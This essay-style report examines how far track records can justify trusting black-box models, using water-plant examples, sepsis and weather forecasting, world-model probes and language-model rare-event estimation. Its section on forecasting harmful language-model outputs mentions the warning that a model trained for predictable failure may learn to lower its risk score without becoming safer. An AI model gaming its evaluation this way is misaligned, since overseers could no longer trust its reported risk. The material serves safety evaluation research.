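If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it would need to have already run for a billion without one. For 95 percent confidence, the future period can be only one nineteenth as long as the past one, so 1,900 days without a miss at the plant would support 95 percent confidence that the next 100 will also pass without one.

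An observer with prior beliefs can reach high confidence sooner, but most of that confidence comes from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants to believe that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to hold that belief before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such a belief can have a scientific basis, but a test record can't provide it.

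They also warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. To be confident that a fix has done no harm, testers have to run the program for a long time again. The same applies to retraining a network. A plant that retrains its network every month can't add up the months without a miss, because it ran a different network each month.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also notes, according to the paper, that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

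*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. If a fleet really were 20 percent safer than human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, for about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it.

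Less severe harms require far fewer test miles. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and a test fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without one to show that its rate is no higher. For reported crashes, the distance is 1.6 million miles. Both distances are minimums because they assume that no injury or crash occurs during the test, but a fleet can drive that far in a month or two.

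The arguments about software and driving therefore show only that black-box testing fails below a certain rate of harm. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful at the water plant, the engineers need about 30,000 proposals for the test, which 30 similar plants could collect in a year by pooling their records. This kind of testing doesn't work for a harm that should never happen even once at any plant.

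### Choosing tests that are more likely to fail

The simplest way to reduce the number of tests is to oversample dangerous cases. The miss rate concerns only harmful changes, so the engineers could collect 299 of them from old incident records or from trials in a side stream, and ignore the millions of harmless proposals. They must then assume that the harmful changes they collect resemble the ones that will arise in use.

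That assumption could easily fail. Suppose the network catches every gross overdose but misses 20 percent of subtle interactions with organic matter. If 90 percent of the harmful changes it evaluates in use are subtle, its true miss rate is 18 percent. But if 90 percent of those in the incident records are gross overdoses, because people notice and report them, the measured miss rate will be about 2 percent. Oversampling also makes the calibration table unreliable, since breaches will be far more common in the test set than in use.

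Importance sampling corrects for oversampling with weights. The engineers draw test cases from a distribution g that favours dangerous conditions, although cases in use follow a distribution f. They multiply each failure by f(x)/g(x), the ratio of the case's probability in use to its probability in the test:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [f(x)/g(x)] × fail(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the network calls change x safe and a breach follows, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 comes during a flood, but the engineers take half of their 1,000 test cases from floods. Each flood case then has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. If the network fails on 50 flood cases and no others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 proposals would contain about one flood case and most likely show no failures.

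The engineers need to know how common floods are, because an error in that figure directly affects the estimate. They also need to sample every condition in which the network might fail. If it fails badly with a new supplier's chemical and the test contains almost no such cases, the estimate will probably be too low, though it may still look precise.

A related method, splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The probability of the event is the probability of the first step, multiplied by the probability of each later step given the one before. Six steps with a probability of one in ten make an event with a probability of one in a million, and testers can estimate each step's probability from a few hundred cases. At the plant, they could start with changes that the network predicts are safe but that bring the contaminant to half the legal limit. They would then test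 similar changes to see how often the contaminant reaches three quarters of the limit, and so on. They would need to be able to run these trials at will, in a simulator or a side stream. The failures would also have to develop gradually, because splitting won't find a fault that takes the contaminant from a normal level to a breach in one jump.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. But their estimates apply to an artificial distribution of prompts that they built with the help of another language model, and changing that distribution changed the estimates substantially. They warn against reading the results as rates of failure in real use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble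 Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and repeatedly move the testing budget towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event, so they don't have to train a separate sampler for the dangerous cases.

Unlike a plain search for failures, these methods estimate how likely a failure is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not establish its probability. A search may find a failure so rare that it will never matter, or look in the wrong place and find nothing. It can still give engineers a fault to fix.

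*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) notes that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during the evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Researchers can avoid this by computing an estimate from the model's weights or by extrapolating from cases that come close to failure.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a small sample

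Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known method of extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to predict a language model's behaviour on many thousands of queries from a few hundred. A query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one the next time, so they measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This shows how risky each query is, even if no harmful answer occurs during the test.

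They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ. To predict the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a distribution approach one of three standard forms. The line is approximately straight for one of these, the Gumbel form.

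For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, which is a score of −1.93. If the fitted line implies that the highest score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries, the highest score among 100,000 will be about −0.93, which is an elicitation probability of about 8 percent.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. That share was 86 percent when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a normal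 distribution to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so an error of that size may matter little in absolute terms, but it would matter to an operator who needs to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

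The experiment also left out some difficulties of real use. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution. They acknowledge that forecasts based on ten values are sensitive to which queries are sampled.

Two later tests gave different results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases of each, 7,725 queries in total, and put 30 percent of them in an evaluation set. A forecast from this set, also based on extreme value theory, reliably predicted how likely the worst of the remaining queries was to exceed various levels of risk. This was a fairly easy test, because the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and the random split would usually have put paraphrases of the same request in both.

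Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method of Jones and colleagues on prompts marked as toxic in a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability, across a set of prompts, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, and the actual value was about 60 times the forecast.

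They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the sample and that the sample includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures later. If one kind of input makes up one query in 10,000, a sample of 250 will probably contain none, but a million queries in deployment will contain about 100. When the sample contains none, the line describes only the other kinds of input. This may be why the method worked better for Jones and colleagues, who generated all the queries about a substance in the same way.

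A better forecasting formula can't solve this if behaviour on common inputs carries little information about behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model, training it to reduce the forecast's error on many task sets so that its worst failures follow the line. In a password-guarding game and a maze with rare traps, this reduced the squared error by factors of about 60 and 14. The training needs many scored cases, including the rare kinds, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

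The plant's engineers could apply the method of Jones and colleagues to near misses. They would record the network's forecast for each of 100 changes that caused a breach, then fit a line to the ten lowest forecasts. They could use the line to estimate how low the lowest forecast might be among 10,000 breaches, and therefore whether the network would let that change through. But the estimate would apply only to the kinds of breach found among those 100.

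## Relying on a track record without understanding: medicine and weather forecasting

Testing has limits, but people often rely on things that have tested well even though nobody fully understands them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. If a good record is enough to justify relying on a drug, it might also be enough to justify relying on a black-box world model.

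### Whether reliability can replace explanation

Defenders of black-box models in medicine argue that medical theories are often less dependable than medical results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Trials can also show that a treatment works even when nobody can correctly explain why. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can understand it will harm some patients. Defenders also point out that doctors can't fully explain their own judgements.

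*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) makes a more general argument about computer simulations. A process is "essentially epistemically opaque" if no human being, with limited time and memory, could check every step that justifies its result. Most computation in science is opaque in this sense, so if justified belief required checking every step, scientists would hardly ever be justified in believing their own simulations. The paper instead adapts reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in a belief if it comes from a reliable process. Its version, computational reliabilism, has four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness tests, the simulation's history of successes and failures, and the expert knowledge behind it.

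There is less of this evidence for the water plant's network than for an ordinary simulation. Verification usually means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, but a trained network has no stated equations. Experts can choose its inputs and judge whether its forecasts look plausible, but they can't check the chemistry behind them. Trust in the network therefore depends mostly on comparing its past forecasts with outcomes.

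The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people should design interpretable models from the start, and that explaining black boxes afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model.

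If an interpretable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to prefer the black box. But researchers have to check whether such a model exists for each task, and Skalse expected that some domains would have none. Some philosophers of medicine reply that even a less accurate model can be better for patients if doctors can interpret it, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with the forecast.

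A neural network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A defender of the network can reply that its forecast was right for patients who would receive the usual care, and that it should not be used to decide who needs that care.

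The plant could easily make this mistake. A track record supports trust only while people keep doing what they did when it was collected. If the operators always run an extra filter when the river is muddy, the log will contain few breaches in muddy water, and the network may learn that muddy water is safe. Its excellent test record might then persuade the operators to turn off the filter. A chemist who could read the model would probably notice the error, but no test on the old log would reveal it.

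### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient, which is one of the easier kinds of model to interpret. But it was proprietary, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* counts proprietary models as black boxes too.

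In 2021, Wong and others published an external validation, a cohort study that compared the model's scores with what happened to patients. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above one without it only 63 percent of the time, a ranking score of 0.63. It flagged 33 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This was worse than the accuracy previously reported for the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports ranking scores from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external validations, so in at least one setting the model scored below the 0.5 expected from chance.

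*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several causes of the model's poor performance, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that depends on the order comes too late to be much help. This supports Rudin's position, because anyone who could read the model would have seen antibiotics among its inputs. But the hospitals could also have discovered the problem by testing the model on their own patients, and Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

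The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is harder to interpret than the first. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits, 7,401 of which involved sepsis, at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

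| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site. The old version's ranking scores at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent researchers' results. The less readable model was therefore more reliable, but Epic had also fixed several faults in the old design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability.

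The table also shows that a track record at one hospital can transfer poorly to another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. The omitted cases were patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients, who made up 30 percent of cases at Michigan. The model caught 60 percent of the other 70 percent, so it flagged only 42 percent of all sepsis patients there in time.

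The 60 percent figure comes from a lenient measure, which counts a patient as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold, however early. Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed each score within 12 hours. At the same thresholds, only 22 to 42 percent of the scores in the 12 hours before sepsis were high enough to raise an alert. Only 3 to 5 percent of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 of them to find one true case.

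The labels had the same kind of weakness as the plant's log. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed counted as healthy. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model was introduced.

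As of August 2025, four years after the 2021 validation, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, and 95 used the second.

### How forecasters checked learned weather models

Weather forecasting allows a more direct test, because forecasters can score physics-based and learned models on the same days. A physics-based model solves equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. Nobody could check every step of a run, but the model's designers know which equations it solves. A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather.

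The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in February 2025. AIFS runs beside the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS was up to 20 percent better on some measures. In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that represent the range of possible weather.

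Before launching the learned ensemble, ECMWF compared it with its physics-based IFS ensemble on a year of weather, from March 2024 to February 2025. Forecasters can score a model against an "analysis", a reconstruction of the atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model, or directly against instrument readings. In the first days of a forecast, the learned ensemble could look worse than the IFS when scored against the IFS's own analyses, but ECMWF found no such deficit against ground stations and weather balloons. Against ground stations, the learned ensemble was better on temperature and the IFS was better on wind. Forecasters could not have seen the weakness on wind, which matters for storm warnings, from an overall score.

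The checks continued after launch. ECMWF also ran learned models from other organisations every day, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and published their scores. According to ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026), users had several months of test data before it replaced both versions of AIFS in May 2026. The makers of a new weather model don't have to wait years to build up a record, because they can run it on past dates and compare its forecasts with the weather measured then, as long as they keep those dates out of its training data.

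### Record-breaking weather

Good average scores are weak evidence of how well a model predicts rare events. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Their data for 2020 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

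The learned models mostly made smaller errors than HRES across all weather over land, but HRES made smaller errors than all three on record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast length, especially a few days ahead. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as though the forecasts had a soft cap near the highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to extrapolate, whereas the physical equations in HRES still apply at temperatures nobody has recorded before.

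Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the study, pointed out in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) that all three models belonged to an older generation. Each gives a single forecast, whereas newer learned models produce ensembles of forecasts. Zhang and colleagues still expected the newer models to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because both generations learn from the same historical data.

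Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested that expectation and reached the opposite conclusion. They also object to the earlier comparison because a learned model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. The average is 39°C, so the model will forecast no record even if it has the probabilities right. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it might forecast 42°C. The difference between the two forecasts would then show only that they have different targets.

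Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with GraphCast on events where both models forecast a record, and HRES still did better. That check guards against favouring a model that forecasts records too often, but it doesn't make an average comparable with a single run.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of 2022 land temperatures from two learned models, GenCast and FGN (which they call WeatherGen and WeatherNext2), with those from the IFS. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than all 50 of the IFS's forecasts. The range was 11 to 21 percent for GenCast and 9 to 17 percent for FGN. On days with heat records, the average forecast of each learned ensemble was off by 1.4 to 2.9°C, compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for the IFS. The learned ensembles were also well calibrated, whereas the IFS underestimated how often records would occur, with about 148 occurring for every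 100 its probabilities implied.

A standard statistical correction removed part of the IFS's disadvantage, and the IFS then missed only 9 to 16 percent of the records. But the corrected version overestimated the number of records, and both learned ensembles still had better Brier scores.

The choice of measurements mattered even more than it had for AIFS. Wessel and colleagues used two reconstructions of the year's weather. One contained 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models clearly outperformed the IFS on the first reconstruction, which came from the same source as some of their training data. On the second, the IFS had a better Brier score for records at some forecast lengths. The learned models did better again when tested against 5,778 weather stations. However, someone who has to protect people from heat would care less about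 which model did better than about how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, which happened for 50 to 52 percent of station records with the learned models and 62 to 63 percent with the IFS.

These results weaken the claim that learned models can't forecast records, but they cover only one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues say the results don't rule out trouble beyond the range of the training data. A local record may also resemble weather seen elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the storm resembled past extremes in other regions. Similarly, a model trained on data from both London and Madrid may handle a temperature that is new to London but familiar in Madrid, so weather that has never occurred anywhere would be a harder test.

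The results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN gave better probabilistic forecasts of a storm's position than the IFS ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the IFS stayed closer to the reference data. FGN therefore has the better record for evacuation plans that depend on where a storm lands, but its underestimates of wind speed are a reason for caution when judging whether a roof will hold.

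### What made the records worth trusting

Both fields produce many outcomes to test predictions against. With 7,401 cases of sepsis, Wong and colleagues could estimate each site's ranking score to within about 0.01. Weather records number in the hundreds of thousands, but one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring places, so there are far fewer independent tests than records. For a harm that happens once in several decades, the 3/n rule implies that we can learn almost nothing from a clean record of ordinary length.

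Feedback is also quick. Hospital staff usually learn within days whether a patient has sepsis, and forecasters learn within about two weeks whether a forecast was right. ECMWF replaced the first version of AIFS less than 15 months after launch. If the plant's network had to predict an illness that takes ten years to appear, the operators would have retrained it many times before they could check the prediction, and they would be checking a model they no longer used.

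Independent scoring is easiest in weather forecasting, because a forecast doesn't change the weather and forecasters can score every one, including the false alarms. In a hospital, an alert may change the treatment and even the diagnosis that researchers later use as a label. At the plant, the operators never see the outcome of a dose that the network blocks. This problem gets worse as the predicted harm gets more serious, because people will be less willing to try a blocked action to check the forecast.

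The models also built their track records while people had other ways to catch their mistakes. Doctors still examined patients whom the sepsis model had missed, and forecasters still had the physics-based IFS. A missed case of sepsis can kill a patient, but the hospital can still count the misses and improve or remove the model. If a single miss would be a catastrophe for everyone, nobody can collect enough misses to measure how often the model fails.

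A clean record is weak evidence of a model's reliability when catastrophes are rare. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe, and a model misses half of the catastrophic ones. If people carry out every action the model calls safe, the chance that 500 proposals pass without a catastrophe is 0.9995^500, or about 78 percent. A perfect model would always produce this record. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to have either model should therefore be only about 56 percent confident, after seeing the record, that they have the perfect one.

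The setting must also stay fairly stable. The sepsis model's accuracy and the threshold it needed both varied between hospitals, so it was tuned and tested at each site. That requires local cases, which a rare harm doesn't provide. A new AI system may also propose actions unlike any in the record, in which case the setting would change just as people began to depend on the model checking its actions.

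Relying on a track record, as doctors have with aspirin and lithium, therefore works for common harms with prompt, measurable outcomes, including serious ones such as sepsis. Rare harms produce too few outcomes to establish a record, and we can't risk missing harms that would end or cripple the learning process. The case for a model that people can read is strongest for these two kinds of harm, because knowing how the model works can supply some of the evidence that a record can't. But the IFS, which is built on well-understood physics, still missed more heat records than the learned models did, so a readable model also needs testing wherever tests are possible.

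Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models in parallel, as ECMWF does. The plant could similarly run a chemical model beside the network and block any dose that either predicts would be harmful. If each missed 10 percent of harmful doses and their errors were independent, together they would miss 1 percent, but if they always missed the same doses, they would still miss 10 percent. The three learned weather models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they shared training data. A second network trained on the plant's log would probably add less protection than a chemical model that a chemist built from known reactions.

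## Testing the model in conditions its training data did not cover

Several different rules can fit the same test record and give different answers outside it. Suppose the water plant has tried doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 milligrams per litre in otherwise identical conditions and measured 10, 20, 30 and 40 micrograms of contaminant per litre. The obvious rule for a dose d is

contaminant = 10d

But this rule fits the four measurements equally well:

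contaminant = 10d + 0.5 × (d − 1)(d − 2)(d − 3)(d − 4)

The added term is zero at every dose the plant has tried. At a dose of 6, it equals 60, so the simple rule predicts 60 micrograms and the longer one predicts 120. If the legal limit is 80, only the simple rule predicts that the dose is safe.

A chemist would probably reject the longer rule as implausible, but the measurements don't rule it out. When several rules fit the data, a neural network also tends to learn some rather than others. This tendency, called its inductive bias, comes from the network's design and training, so it may differ from the chemist's. As with the tank detector that learned to tell night from day, engineers have to test the network in conditions where plausible rules give different answers.

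### Directions without a consistent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the Manhattan experiment that Quanta Magazine described. The researchers started with a street map of 4,580 intersections and the start and end points of real taxi rides. They turned routes into sequences of directions, such as "north, east, east", and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly altered the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city.

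All three models nearly always predicted a legal next turn. On new pairs of start and destination, 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

Legal next turns are weak evidence, though, that a model has learned a correct map. For example, in one simple game, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. A test can detect that the program ignores the board only if it uses sequences of moves long enough to fill a column.

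Vafa and colleagues therefore used two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two partial routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both, so a model with a consistent map should accept the same ones after both. The distinction test takes two partial routes that end in different situations and checks whether the model recognizes which continuations are possible after one but not the other. They also added detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached.

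| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction (recall, 1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, 1% chance of detour per turn | Valid, 10% chance | Valid, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes of that length would include at least one. About a third of the first model's routes failed, which suggests it seldom recovered from even one detour.

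The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. Their procedure added a false street only when a route required it. The map from the random-walk model still contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

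Yet the random-walk model handled detours almost perfectly until they became extremely frequent. An incoherent implied map is therefore a warning that a model may fail at some new task, but engineers still have to test the model on the task they care about. The random-walk model's advantage probably came from its training data, which included turns that no sensible driver would take. It was also larger than the first model and had about 30 times as many training routes. But the model trained with altered street lengths was just as large, had ten times as many routes as the first, and did worst of all. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

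The plant's log is more like the shortest routes, because operators tried only changes they thought sensible. For training a network to judge unusual doses, data from some randomly chosen doses in a side stream may be more useful than several more years of data from ordinary operation.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

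F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems the model had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, so a perfect score is 1.

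They then used what they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity to predict that depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine an orbit under Newton's laws. They retrained the transformer briefly on each dataset and looked at how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newton's description of an orbit, each retrained version should have made closely related predictions for two orbits with nearly the same masses, positions and velocities. For comparison, they trained an "oracle", a simple model that received the Newtonian quantities directly. Unlike the oracle, the transformer often made different predictions for very similar orbits and similar predictions for very different ones.

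The researchers also tested the transformer more directly, by having it predict forces. Given 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They also retrained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched by computer for a formula that matched its predictions. Searches on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The details of each formula may not mean much, because such a search returns a formula even when there is no law to find. But the same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

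Their results on Othello suggest that such a network instead learns only what its original task requires. When they trained models to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Similarly, a network that learns to predict breaches from ordinary doses may ignore any chemistry that makes no difference at those doses.

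*From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, attributes much of the failure to how the researchers encoded the orbits. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that the published model had learned this only roughly. They instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up.

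The new transformer predicted orbits well, but what it learned depended on how many past positions it could use. When it could use 100, the researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the model's internal activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they could read the forces (R² about 0.999) better than the ellipse. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because they give the planet's location and velocity, but too few to fit an ellipse.

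So a transformer can learn something close to Newton's law, which corrects the 2025 result. But a developer who selected models by their test scores would have picked the version that fitted ellipses, because it predicted orbits more accurately than the version that computed forces. An ellipse describes a planet's path only when nothing but the sun pulls on it appreciably, and the training data covered only that case. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model must learn the mechanism to be reliable far outside its training data, but their experiments don't test this. They also had to know which quantities to look for in the activations, and the plant's engineers may not know which reactions matter.

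### A ladder of evidence for learned simulators

Developers of robots and self-driving cars have begun to test controllers inside video-generating world models, recording whether the simulated robot or car crashes. Engineers can check the physics of a conventional simulator before using it to judge a controller. With a learned simulator, they have to evaluate the simulator as well as the controller.

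One reason is what Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call the action-coverage gap. A driving model learns what follows from the actions that human drivers chose. A controller under test may choose actions that people rarely take, and for those the model has little or no data. They propose a ladder of five levels, each of which requires all the levels below it:

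- L0, generation quality: the video looks realistic and stays stable. This alone gives no reason to accept a verdict.
- L1, action-robust: different actions lead to correspondingly different futures, though these may not match what would really happen.
- L2, envelope-declared: the developers state the range of conditions and the length of forecast for which the model's reactions match reality. The system detects and refuses anything outside that range.
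- L3, failure-attributable: when a run ends badly, the developers can tell whether the simulator or the controller was at fault. They need records of real failures to establish this.
- L4, verdict-transfer-validated: within the stated range, success in the simulator correlates with measured success in the real world. Only at this level do verdicts count as evidence of safety.

Oefinger and colleagues tried out the lower levels by testing two driving models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips. For each clip, they commanded one of eight manoeuvres, such as a left curve, and used a separate network to identify what the car did in the generated video.

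| | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Clips that followed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Clips that ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest forecast with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video than Epona but followed commands less well. The separate network's own error on real clips was 0.77 metres, too small to explain the difference between the two models. Two models are too few to show how often realism and command-following diverge, and the comparison wasn't perfectly even, because Vista's clips came from an earlier benchmark while the researchers generated Epona's themselves. But one clear case is enough to show that realistic video can't replace a test of how well a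 model follows commands.

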